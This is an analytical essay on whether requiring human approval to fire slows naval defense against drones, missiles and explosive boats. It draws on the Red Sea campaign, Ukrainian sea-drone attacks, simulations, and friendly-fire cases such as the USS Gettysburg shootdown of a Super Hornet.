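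Officers of all nationalities described intense time pressure. They worried about drones that returned no clear response to an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, and about the political consequences of hitting the wrong target. They also said that experience and simulated drills helped them react accurately more than purely technical training did.

The paper doesn't report how many officers took part or how many came from each navy, so a finding about "Italian crews" could rest on a handful of people. Spain did not join Aspides, so it is unclear what operations its officers were describing. The paper also describes the American system inconsistently, with crews that have flat structures and delegated authority in one place and "more centralized authorization" in another.

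Simoneau-Byrne and colleagues also did not measure whether the centralized navies fired later. If a crew had to call its capital before each shot, a one-minute call would rule out many missile interceptions. It would matter much less against a slow drone that the radar had detected 50 kilometers away. But the call might have been a single confirmation at the start of a patrol, which would not delay firing during an attack. European navies also do not all follow the same practice, as the example of HMS Diamond's air warfare officer shows.

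### Nine seconds, 20 seconds or two minutes

Crews had "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish to deal with an anti-ship ballistic missile, Robertson told reporters in May 2024. In that time, they had to establish whether the missile was coming towards them and whether their weapons could reach it, and make sure nobody was out on deck. Nobody had used such missiles in combat before the Houthis did, and Robertson's estimate has become the best-known figure from the campaign.

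British officers reported having longer to react. Those on HMS Diamond told the BBC, in *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks*, that they had two minutes from the first shout of "fireball", the code for a missile launch. The missile would be flying at more than three times the speed of sound, or roughly a kilometer a second.

These figures probably measure different things. A missile traveling a kilometer a second covers about 120 kilometers in two minutes, a plausible distance between a launcher in Yemen and a ship. A 20-second flight would put the launcher only about 20 kilometers away. Robertson's nine to 20 seconds therefore seems more likely to be the time his crew took to decide and shoot, or the time they had left once the missile was in range, than the missile's whole flight time.

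The number of missiles the crew can handle depends on which reading is correct. If the crew takes 20 seconds to decide on each missile, has two minutes before impact, and must launch the interceptor 40 seconds before impact, it has 80 seconds for decisions. That is enough for four missiles, or eight if each decision takes nine seconds. If the crew has only 20 seconds in all, it can handle one missile, and only if someone in the room already has permission to fire.

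More staff would help in the first case, because a second officer could judge four more missiles, as in the invented battery. Another officer would make no difference in the second case, because two people can't make one decision in half the time. Earlier warning, authority given in advance, and software that prepares the decision would help instead. If these still left too little time for a person to decide, the crew would need a weapon that fires by itself, even against a single missile.

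Simoneau-Byrne and colleagues report that officers' "decision windows" for defensive fire were even shorter, often under five to eight seconds. They don't say which weapons this figure applies to or whether anyone timed it. It can't be typical of drones that radar has tracked for some time, because a drone at 185 km/h moves only about 400 meters in eight seconds. It might describe a missile that a ship detects late, or the last moments before a crew has to stop waiting for a better identification.

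All of these times are recollections. The Navy has recordings of the engagements, but it hasn't published a distribution of decision times from them.

### How many targets came at once

A crew facing many weapons may not have to deal with them all at once. On October 19, 2023, USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles during a ten-hour engagement that the U.S. Navy called its most intense combat engagement since the Second World War. The table shows the main attacks for which the number of weapons is public.

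| Attack | Defenders | Drones shot down | Missiles shot down | Duration | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2023 | USS Carney | 15 | 4 | 10 hours | 32 minutes |
| December 26, 2023 | USS Laboon and fighters | 12 | 5 | 10 hours | 35 minutes |
| January 9, 2024 | Four warships and eight fighters | 18 | 3 | — | — |
| March 19, 2024 | Eisenhower's strike group and aircraft | over 36 | — | — | — |
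| April 3, 2024 | USS Gravely and other US forces | 2 | 1 | about 6 hours | about 2 hours |

For the attacks with a known duration, it's possible to estimate how many targets were within reach at a given moment:

average number in reach = arrivals per minute × minutes each stays in reach

Suppose a destroyer can engage a drone from 50 kilometers away. At 185 km/h, the drone takes about 16 minutes to arrive. On October 19, Carney faced 19 weapons in 600 minutes, so an average of about half a target was within range at any time (19 ÷ 600 × 16). The result for December 26 is slightly lower. These estimates are somewhat high because a cruise missile covers the same distance in a few minutes.

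The weapons won't have arrived at even intervals, though, and none of the accounts records the most that were in the air at once. The attack of January 9, 2024 is a better test of what happens when weapons arrive close together. An electronic warfare specialist on HMS Diamond called it a "big swarm attack, which escalated very quickly". The Christian Science Monitor's *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle* (2024), an Associated Press report, gives the total as 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and one ballistic missile.

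Even if all 21 weapons had been in reach at the same moment, one officer would not have had to handle them all. Naval News' *'Battle of the BAM'* (2025) says the destroyers Gravely, Laboon and Mason took part, along with Diamond and eight Super Hornet fighters. An air defense commander listed the incoming weapons one by one. The crew of a Hawkeye radar plane directed fighters towards drones closing on merchant ships.

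Diamond shot down seven of the drones. If all seven had appeared together at 50 kilometers, an officer who took 20 seconds over each would have finished in two minutes and 20 seconds, well within the 16 minutes available. A single officer who took a minute over each of all 18 drones would have needed 18 minutes, slightly more than the time available, but the crews had split the work among several ships and aircraft.

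The figures for whole deployments also suggest a light average load with a few very busy days. Carney had 51 engagements in six months, or one every three and a half days. It isn't clear whether an engagement means one weapon or one attack. If it means one weapon, the 19 that Carney shot down on October 19 and the 14 drones it shot down in a single fight in December make up nearly two-thirds of the total. USS Laboon destroyed 27 drones and missiles in about nine months, according to Warrior Maven's *How the Navy's USS Laboon Destroyed 13 Houthi Drones, 6 Missiles*.

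Counting interceptions misses some of the decisions. While BBC reporters were aboard Diamond, the Houthis launched four ballistic missiles in one night and another missile two days later. The crew went to full alert and tracked the missiles, but none threatened the ship, and Diamond didn't fire. Robertson also recalled days when the Houthis launched something that never reached the Red Sea. Each of these launches took up the crew's attention, as did every friendly jet they had to identify.

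### Months on alert

Even at a slow average rate of attack, crews had to stay ready for a very long time. In June 2024 destroyers like Laboon were spending six days out of seven near or off Yemen, and some ships had been in the region for more than seven months. Most of Diamond's crew of 224 worked shifts of eight to 12 hours. Their captain, Commander Pete Evans, found the concentration exhausting, with long quiet stretches and then "a few really short intense spikes" of danger.

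Even in quiet periods, the ships' radars kept showing false contacts. The former destroyer commander quoted by Ziezulewicz said these can look like something heading for the ship at 780 knots, about 1,440 km/h, and then vanish. Sand in the Red Sea air adds to them. The ships' Aegis system filters out some of this clutter, and sailors learn to dismiss the rest. He warned that they "could end up dropping a missile" from the screen, mistaking it for clutter. A sailor could make that mistake even with plenty of time to decide.

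He also worried about radar and computer failures, and about watch teams that lose experienced members between training and deployment. But crews got used to the work. A petty officer on USS Mason told USNI News that the early days were tense and that launches later became part of "an everyday rhythm". Familiarity probably helped crews make routine decisions faster, though it may also have made them more likely to dismiss a contact as clutter.

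Commanders tried to manage fatigue. The Eisenhower's captain, Christopher Hill, told TWZ in *Carrier Captain In Combat* that he arranged watches to suit the body's daily rhythm and let people sleep. In CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, who was in charge of requirements for the Navy's surface ships, described early work with rings that measure sailors' sleep and stress. The rings could give a captain some evidence of whether a sailor was fit to take the watch. No public data link tiredness to slower or worse decisions to fire in this campaign.

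### Adjusting the system between attacks

The Navy improved its radars and tactics during the fighting. Ships sent engagement data to specialists in the United States, who quickly reviewed it and told the crews what they had done well or should change. According to Fabey in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*, Carney's sailors could send data on their system's performance in real time. They then adjusted Aegis to suit the conditions, since its performance varies even between morning and evening.

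In November 2024, the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale also used advice from shore to adjust the ship's radar and tactics, at least three times in the six to nine hours before the Houthis attacked it in the Bab el-Mandeb strait. Hill said his sailors sometimes changed their methods the same day they found a weakness, and that the Navy was passing on lessons "all the way down to the software-level detail".

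These officers mostly describe new settings and procedures, and none of them mentions a change that removed human approval. A better-tuned radar can detect a missile earlier and show fewer false contacts, which gives the officer more time for each real one. Part of the apparent limit on human decisions may therefore come from how well technicians have set up the radar.

### Using guns and aircraft to save missiles

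The supply of interceptors was a constant concern. The Navy fired about $1 billion worth of munitions between October 2023 and May 2024, Pyle said. It could not yet reload a ship's vertical missile launchers at sea, so a crew that emptied them would have to leave the fight to rearm.

Carney's crew found that some targets were predictable enough to shoot with the ship's five-inch gun. Diamond destroyed one drone with a 30 mm cannon instead of a Sea Viper missile, which costs more than £1 million. The BBC reports that the crew operated the gun remotely from the operations room, while Forces News says a sailor aimed it by hand without targeting technology.

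Using a gun to save a missile leaves the crew less time to respond, because a gun has a shorter range. A drone flying at 185 km/h takes more than three minutes to cover the last ten kilometers, so an officer can let it come closer and still have time to launch a missile if the gun misses. A cruise missile at 900 km/h covers that distance in 40 seconds, and a ballistic missile covers it in about ten seconds. Pyle said the Navy would not field a cheaper weapon that put the crew at unacceptable risk.

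Fighters did much of the work against drones, shooting down several dozen by Hill's count. The Navy fitted Super Hornets with extra Sidewinder missiles and raised the maximum weight at which they could land on the carrier, so they could return with unused missiles. On some nights every jet that could fly was in the air. A fighter brings more interceptors and a crew who can identify drones themselves. It raises all three limits in the capacity formula, but it also gives the ships another friendly aircraft to track.

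### The missile that came within a mile

In the best-known close call, on January 30, 2024, a single Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of USS Gravely before the ship stopped it with its Phalanx, an automated rapid-fire gun used as a last line of defense. A US official confirmed the distance to Military Times but wouldn't explain why the crew had used the gun rather than a longer-range weapon (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). In earlier attacks, destroyers had stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

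At about 900 km/h, a cruise missile takes 50 to 60 seconds to cover eight miles and about seven seconds to cover the last mile. So the missile spent at least about 45 seconds inside the distance at which ships had usually stopped such weapons. The radar may have lost it in clutter or found it late, an interceptor may have missed, or the crew may have hesitated over what it was. Only hesitation would be a failure to decide in time. Even that wouldn't show that the crew had too many decisions to make, because the public accounts mention only one missile.

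The gun would also have been too late to remove all the danger. ABC 17 News' *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* cites an estimate that large pieces of a destroyed missile can fly up to 500 meters and can pierce unarmored parts of a ship from about 200 meters.

No Houthi weapon had hit a US Navy ship by January 2025, so there were no hits that late approval could explain. That is a good record for crews whose officers had authority to fire, though none of the captains said whether their ships ever fired missiles automatically. The record doesn't cover the full-scale combat with the Houthis that the carrier Harry S. Truman was in by March 2025.

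Merchant ships fared worse. On May 18, 2024, for example, a ballistic missile hit an oil tanker. Nieberg doesn't say whether a warship was close enough to intercept it. If none was, the navies had too few ships to cover the area, and faster approval to fire would not have protected the tanker.

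## Do attacks by explosive boats overload a ship's crew?

The Houthis have also attacked ships with explosive uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), and Ukraine has sunk several Russian warships with them. An operator steers the boat remotely or programs its course. It explodes near the ship's waterline, so the blast lets in water.

Ukraine's Magura V5 drone boat is 5.5 meters long. According to TWZ's *Ukrainian Drone Boats Sink Russian Navy Patrol Ship* (2024), it cruises at 22 knots, can reach 42 knots and has a range of 450 nautical miles, about 830 kilometers. It can carry 320 kilograms, at least six times the weight of the original Shahed's warhead. It communicates by satellite or through a radio network with an airborne relay.

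From a bridge ten meters above the water, the horizon is about 11 kilometers away, but darkness and waves can hide a low-lying explosive boat even at three kilometers.

Operators usually send several boats. If the boats come from different sides, the crew has to watch all round the ship and divide its fire. The boats can also strike one after another. A hit on the stern may wreck the propellers and leave the ship unable to turn away. A later boat can steer for the hole the first one made.

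### Two and a half minutes

At 40 knots, a boat covers just over 20 meters a second. If a lookout first sees it three kilometers away, it reaches the ship in 146 seconds. An officer who needs 20 seconds to approve fire at each boat can approve fire at seven in that time, which is more than Ukraine is known to have sent against any of the ships described below.

The guns have less time than the officer, because the lookout can see a boat before it is in range. *Design, Engineering and Assessment of Merchant and Military Sealift Command Defense* (Da Costa Canena and Fairbrother, 2025) assumes a range of 1.5 kilometers for a modern 30 mm gun. A boat at 40 knots crosses that distance in 73 seconds.

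Suppose six boats approach together, two such guns can fire at them, and each gun needs 30 seconds to stop a boat. The table shows how many boats the guns stop before impact under three kinds of permission to fire.

| Boats first seen at | Time to impact | 20-second approval for each boat | One 20-second approval for all six | Permission given beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 146 s | 4 | 4 | 4 |
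| 2 km | 97 s | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 km | 73 s | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 km | 49 s | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At three kilometers, the need for approval doesn't delay firing, because the officer decides on the first boats while they are still out of range. Two boats hit the ship whether the officer approves each boat separately or the whole group at once. A third gun would stop both of them with group approval, but only one with separate approvals.

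If a crew first detects the boats at one kilometer, even a single 20-second decision uses up the time the guns need, and only a crew that already has permission to fire stops any boats. An investigator might then blame slow approval, although the lookouts could have prevented the problem by seeing the boats earlier.

The example makes the gunners' task look easier than it is. A 30 mm shell leaves the barrel at about 970 meters a second, so it takes at least a second and a half to travel 1.5 kilometers. A boat at 40 knots moves about 30 meters in that time, nearly six times the length of a Magura, so the shell will miss if the boat turns after the gunner fires.

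### The Ivanovets and the Sergei Kotov

On the night of February 1, 2024, Ukrainian drone boats sank the Russian missile corvette Ivanovets in Lake Donuzlav, a Crimean inlet with a narrow opening to the Black Sea. The security consultancy Ambrey counted as many as six boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Sinks Another Russian Warship Using Drone Boats* (2024). Ukraine's video shows the corvette firing at several of them as they approach, some towards its stern.

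The shells hit the water without stopping the boats, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone operator reveals details*. The pilot it quotes told CNN that no warship could maneuver as well as these boats. CNN watched one of the boats make tight turns at speed on autopilot.

bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine uses satellite guided naval drone* (2024) reports that the boats got into the base undetected and then attacked in sequence. This is compatible with the video if the Russians missed the boats at the entrance and noticed them only when they were close. The crew had reason to be watching, since Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI thought the Ivanovets was probably on patrol against saboteurs or naval drones (Business Insider's *A Russian ship sunk last week was taken out* (2024)). A Russian Telegram channel reported three hits, according to TWZ's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Navy Missile Corvette In Drone Boat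 Attack*.

Someone aboard evidently decided to fire, so the best explanation is that the crew saw the boats late and then missed. Waiting for permission might have delayed the first shots, but nobody has published the time between detection and impact.

Two weeks later, Magura boats sank the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov, which may have had 87 crew aboard (Babel's *GUR at least 7 sailors died and 6 others were injured* (2024)). It is unclear what its crew saw or fired.

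The patrol ship Sergei Kotov sank near the Kerch Strait on the night of March 4 to 5, 2024. Ukraine's military intelligence said it had used five Magura explosive boats, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine intel destroys another Russian navy ship “Sergei Kotov”* (2024). Militarnyi's *Ukrainian drones strike Russian patrol ship Sergey Kotov* (2024) reports that footage shows the ship firing a few seconds before a powerful explosion. The attack damaged both sides of the ship, killed seven sailors and wounded six, according to Ukrainian figures in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 5, 2024* (2024).

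If the shooting began five seconds before impact, the nearest boat was only about 100 meters away, and the main failure was that the crew saw it too late. But Ukraine chose which footage to release, and the crew may have been firing for some time before the clip starts. Ukraine also has little reason to publish videos of boats that Russian gunners stopped, so the known cases make the boats look harder to stop than they are.

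### Later attacks

The Houthis used only one boat in the first successful boat attack of their campaign. On June 12, 2024, a white craft five to seven meters long hit the bulk carrier Tutor in the Red Sea, according to Janes. The explosion flooded the engine room and left one sailor missing, and the rest of the crew abandoned ship (CENTCOM's *Update on M/V Tutor and M/V Verbena* (2024)). The Tutor later sank. A video, probably shot by one of its crew, shows the boat curving in towards the ship, so people aboard saw it coming, but they had no naval gun and no warship was close enough to use one.

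In 2025 a Ukrainian-led team used Magura V7 boats against NATO forces in an exercise off Portugal and "sank" at least one frigate. A Ukrainian participant told the German newspaper FAZ that his team won all five scenarios, but the rules counted the attackers as the winners, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *How Ukraine "sank" NATO frigate with drones during military exercises* (2026). UNN's *Ukraine 'sank' at least one NATO frigate in exercises* reports that the NATO side didn't realize the boats had destroyed the frigate, so if the participant is right, its crew never had a target to approve.

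The attack that looks most like saturation took place on November 22, 2026, in the Libyan port of Benghazi, where the Russian corvette Merkury had docked for fuel and supplies. Two Libyan military officials said defenders destroyed at least four boats and two others hit the ship, which capsized at the dock (Magdy (2026), *Suspected Ukrainian sea drones hit Russian warship at Benghazi naval base*). Another boat reportedly hit a cargo ship offshore. That would bring the total to seven, the number President Zelensky gave for the operation (PBS News, *Zelenskyy hails Ukraine's attack on a Russian warship* (2026)). A Libyan television channel claimed that local forces destroyed at least 12 more boats, which doesn't fit that total.

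Sutton (2026), in *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified*, used a photograph of one disabled boat to identify it as a type that Ukraine's security service calls the Sea Baby II. The service says a mothership at sea launched the boats, while the Libyan officials said they came from a base in western Libya. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, consider the mothership more likely but unproven. Launching from the sea would let Ukraine surprise ships far from the war.

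According to the Libyan figures, the defenders stopped four of the six boats aimed at the corvette but still lost the ship. The first four may have kept them too busy to stop the last two. But the officials didn't say who destroyed the boats or with what, so it isn't known whether the defenders had too few guns or gunners, had too little warning, or couldn't make decisions fast enough. The crew may also have had few people on watch because the ship was in a foreign port.

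### Simulated swarms against ships

Simulations can at least show whether a ship failed to see an attacker or failed to hit it. *UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, modeled eight flying drones attacking a lone destroyer on its way into port. Four homed in on the ship's radar signals, and people on shore and in a fishing boat steered the other four. All eight flew at 250 km/h.

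The ship has a 40% chance of detecting each drone at 1,000 meters. If it fails to detect it there, it has a 50% chance at 500 meters and a 60% chance at 250. It then defends itself with Phalanx and smaller guns. Each drone that survives has a 90% chance of hitting the ship.

Across 500 runs, an average of 3.82 of the eight drones hit the ship. With ten drones, the average was 5.4. The chance that the ship never detects a given drone is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%, so about one of the eight goes undetected, which accounts for roughly 0.9 of the 3.82 hits. The ship detected the other drones that hit it, some very late, but didn't destroy them.

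This is why better guns helped more than better sensors. Extra Phalanx guns cut the average number of hits to 2.50, at an estimated cost of $816 million to equip 62 destroyers and run the guns for 12 years. Adding jammers against the steered drones reduced it to 1.56, and decoys against the radar-homing ones to 1.12. Improving the guns much further brought smaller gains, because guns can't hit drones the crew hasn't found.

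Balbuena and colleagues included no delay for human approval, and about four drones still hit the ship. Their drones cover the last kilometer in 14 seconds, so an officer who took 20 seconds to decide would be too late for the guns to fire. They describe an automatic mode in which software issues firing orders under preset criteria, and they in effect assume either that the ship uses this mode or that its gunners have advance permission to fire.

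The numbers are rough because the students had to use public data and guesses. They give the Phalanx 1.25 seconds per attempt in one place and half a second in another, and the reported kills fit the shorter time better. The simulated destroyer also fires no missiles, though real destroyers in the Red Sea used them to shoot down drones much farther away.

Da Costa Canena and Fairbrother, at the same school, simulated attacks on merchant ships by drones and by explosive boats, singly or in groups of five. In the defense they favored, a destroyer detects the attackers and fires guided shells at them. Each merchant ship also has an uncrewed escort boat with a 30 mm gun to shoot any that get past. With the better of two radars, this defense stopped more than 94% of attackers at about half the cost of relying on the destroyer's missiles.

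They gave a guided shell a 63% chance of success against a boat, and the escort's gun 96%. A detected boat would therefore survive one attempt by each only about 1.5% of the time (0.37 × 0.04). Detection mattered more. With the better radar, up to 70% fewer ships were hit.

The model favors the defense by assuming that once the radar detects one boat in a group, it detects them all, and by leaving out the boats' speed. In the model, therefore, five boats don't compete for the gun's time as they would in the table above, and no officer can fall behind. The results support buying good radars and escorts, but they can't show whether people could approve the shots.

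### Automatic guns and fishing boats

Proposing those escorts comes close to proposing automatic guns. The turret that Da Costa Canena and Fairbrother considered combines a gun with radar, cameras, a laser rangefinder and a radio-signal detector. Software could use these sensors to find and follow a boat, then fire either on the order of a person on the destroyer or by itself. The turret holds up to 200 rounds and can fire 200 a minute, so continuous fire would empty it in one minute, while a 40-knot boat is in range for 73 seconds.

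Crewless gunboats already exist. Altman and Ellis-Jones (2026), in *Ukraine Claims First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat*, report that one attacked another crewless boat with a machine gun, though a person may have chosen the target.

The main difficulty is that civilian boats share the water. Small fishing boats don't carry military transponders, and many are about the size of an explosive boat. A picture in Shipping Australia's *Dry bulker sinks after waterborne Houthi attack* (2024) shows two dummies aboard the boat that sank the Tutor. Software trained to hold fire when it detects people would have let that boat through, but without that rule it might kill fishermen.

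Speed is a better clue, because few fishing boats travel at 40 knots, but an attacker can approach slowly and sprint only at the end. From 500 meters, the sprint takes 24 seconds, too little time for either gun in the example to stop even one boat. In 2000, al-Qaida suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS Cole with an explosive boat in the port of Aden and killed 17 people aboard, according to ABC News' *Yemen's Houthi rebels launch boat-borne bomb attack against Greek-owned ship*. The fishing boat in the 2012 simulation poses another problem, because it carries the people steering the drones but never attacks the ship itself.

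A crew that is unsure about a boat can test it by hailing it, sounding a horn or firing a warning shot. If that takes a minute, a crew that sees a 40-knot boat at three kilometers can finish before the boat comes within range of the guns. If they first see it at 1.5 kilometers, they will finish 13 seconds before it reaches the ship. A machine could give the same warnings, but it would need the same time to see whether the boat turned away.

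American rules may also treat boats differently from drones and missiles, because it isn't always clear whether a small boat has people aboard, and the exemption from senior review doesn't cover systems that target people.

An automatic gun would be safest in water without civilian traffic, such as a naval harbor that closes at night. But there a commander can also tell gunners in advance to fire at any boat that enters. In crowded water like the southern Red Sea, that order would endanger fishermen whether gunners or a machine carried it out.

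## Do mass attacks make defenders shoot down their own side?

Air defense crews that fire by mistake often endanger pilots on their own side. On July 11, 1943, Allied gunners in and around Sicily, who had been under German air attack, saw low-flying aircraft dropping what they thought were parachute mines, and more than 5,000 guns opened fire. The aircraft were 144 American transports carrying 2,000 paratroopers, and senior commanders had tried beforehand to keep Allied gunners from firing on them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) reports that the gunners destroyed 23 transports and badly damaged 37, and that 229 paratroopers were killed, wounded or missing.

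### How crews tell friend from enemy

Crews have several ways to identify a contact, and an attack can weaken all of them.

An identification friend or foe (IFF) query fails if the aircraft's transponder is broken, as happened with a British Tornado that a US Patriot battery shot down in 2003. It can also fail because of a fault in the defender's systems. Sailors on the cruiser USS Gettysburg described old replies that stayed on the screen, encrypted replies that never appeared, and replies that didn't match the tracks from the fleet's shared radar network, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

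Data links such as NATO's Link 16 let friendly aircraft report their own positions, so the air defense crew doesn't have to ask. If the link drops, the last reported position becomes outdated. A jet flying at 800 km/h covers about 13 kilometers in a minute, so after a short outage that position may be closer to another contact than to the jet.

Flight corridors don't need radio. Planners reserve a route, height and time for returning aircraft, and air-defence crews hold fire at anything that keeps to them. This works only if the crews know the plan and the pilots can follow it. During an attack, commanders may send jets somewhere new at short notice, and a pilot whose jet is damaged or short of fuel may fly straight home.

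Speed and height can distinguish friendly aircraft from incoming weapons in the easy cases. A contact at 185 km/h is not a fighter on its way to a target, and no aircraft falls like a ballistic missile. But cruise missiles fly at about the speed of a fast jet, and the newer Geran drones come much closer to that speed than earlier ones did. Direction doesn't help much near an aircraft carrier either, because a jet coming in to land and an incoming missile are both heading for the ship.

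The oldest way to identify an aircraft is to look at it, but this can fail even in daylight. In 1994, after a visual check, two US F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

### How errors grow with the number of friendly tracks

Suppose a crew misjudges 1% of the friendly aircraft on its screen as hostile. The average number of errors is:

errors = friendly tracks × share misjudged

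At an error rate of 1% per friendly track, defenders would make an average of 0.1 errors with 10 friendly tracks and two with 200. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10% with 10 tracks and 87% with 200.

Nobody has published a measured curve of how this share changes as decision time shrinks, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose each check, such as an IFF query or a look at the flight plan, takes ten seconds and fails to recognize one friendly aircraft in ten. Defenders mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy only if every check fails to recognize it.

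| Time per track | Checks completed | Friends misjudged | Errors among 10 | Errors among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 3 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 20 s | 2 | 1% | 0.1 | 2 |
| 10 s | 1 | 10% | 1 | 20 |

In this model, each check the crew has to skip multiplies the errors by ten. Real checks are less independent than those in the model. If one fault disables both IFF and the data link, a crew that spends 30 seconds on each aircraft may make no fewer errors than one that spends 10.

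A hostile label is least reliable when a small attack arrives among many friendly aircraft, which is roughly what Gettysburg faced. If a crew tracks 200 friendly aircraft and mislabels 1% of them as hostile, it mislabels two, whether the enemy sends four weapons or 400. Assuming the crew labels every enemy weapon correctly, two of the six hostile labels are wrong in the smaller attack, compared with two of 402 in the larger one.

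### USS Gettysburg, December 22, 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defense for the strike group around the carrier Harry S. Truman, but had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. An earlier ten-day group exercise had shrunk to two days for lack of a refueling ship, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on December 18, and its crew took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen three days later. Many of those on watch in its combat information center didn't understand when the strikes would happen or how the jets would return.

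The Navy's 152-page investigation, which Air Force Times summarized, gives the times in UTC, a few hours behind local time.

| Time, December 21 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches its attack on Yemen |
| 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected; commanders switch strike jets to air defense |
| Later | The jets receive orders to return, and a new watch takes over on Gettysburg |
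| 11:25–11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two Super Hornets |
| About 11:30 p.m. | Almost five minutes have passed without an order from the strike group's watch captain to stop |

The change of plan surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who raised his concern with his superiors. As the jets came back, a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the shots. The radar on the Hawkeye plane overhead was also faulty. Gettysburg's IFF had failed, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch didn't know. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

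The pilot of the first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned towards him. He and his weapons officer ejected just before it struck. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, then another missile heading towards them. They made several mayday calls, lit the afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

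At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact the screen had shown as an enemy missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake spread, but Gettysburg's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the finding that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

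Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent, given everything he could have known at the time. They also noted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates didn't challenge what they saw. Business Insider reports that fatigue may also have contributed.

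The cruiser USS Gettysburg was not facing a saturation attack when it shot down a friendly F/A-18. A US official said the cruiser's group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, with other drones reported in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Much of the air traffic was friendly, and Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes an air picture that filled up quickly as jets returned.

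Investigators also found that the strike group as a whole had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. In the last minute, Hodges may have felt he had very little time, since a cruise missile at 900 km/h covers 20 kilometers in 80 seconds. But the IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks, and the crew could have dealt with the problems, or at least told the next watch about them, long before any missile was in the air.

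A more automated system that fired by itself at any unknown contact approaching like a missile would probably have hit the same jets, perhaps sooner, and might have fired at the third, because it would have been missing the same IFF replies. Gettysburg already had one of the most modern versions of the Aegis combat system in service, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

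A different kind of automation could well have prevented the shooting. Software could sound an alarm when IFF stops working, pass the warning to the next watch, and block a shot at any track that IFF had earlier identified as friendly. A person would still have to approve each shot, and would have to override the block before firing at one of those tracks. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

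The case also gives a rough check on the 1% used above. If, as a guess, American ships in the Red Sea judged 100 friendly aircraft a day between October 19, 2023 and the night of the shooting, they made 43,000 judgments over 430 days. Two of those ended with a missile fired at a friendly aircraft, or about one in 20,000. A crew's error rate on an ordinary night is therefore probably far below 1%. But Gettysburg targeted three friendly aircraft in a short time on one night, so the errors clearly weren't independent, and an average over many quiet months is a poor guide to the error rate on a night when IFF is down.

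### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of March 2, 2026, local time, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Jennings (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026* that neither country had named the unit. Many people assumed a ground battery such as a Patriot had fired.

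Within days the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three with three missiles. The War Zone said the Journal's sources were three people familiar with initial reports. Several Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one hit a base and killed six Americans.

Video that appears genuine shows the Kuwaiti jet close to an F-15E in a clear blue sky. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, concludes that the pilot probably fired heat-seeking missiles at aircraft within sight. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick he had no idea how anyone could make this mistake. His best explanation was that a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see. He thought an accidental launch could explain one loss, but not three.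 Some commentators have wondered whether the pilot fired deliberately, which Newdick finds hard to believe.

Crewed Iranian aircraft were a real threat. A Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers that week, so a fast jet over the Gulf could have been hostile. But a pilot close enough to see an F-15E has much better information than a battery crew looking at a dot on a screen.

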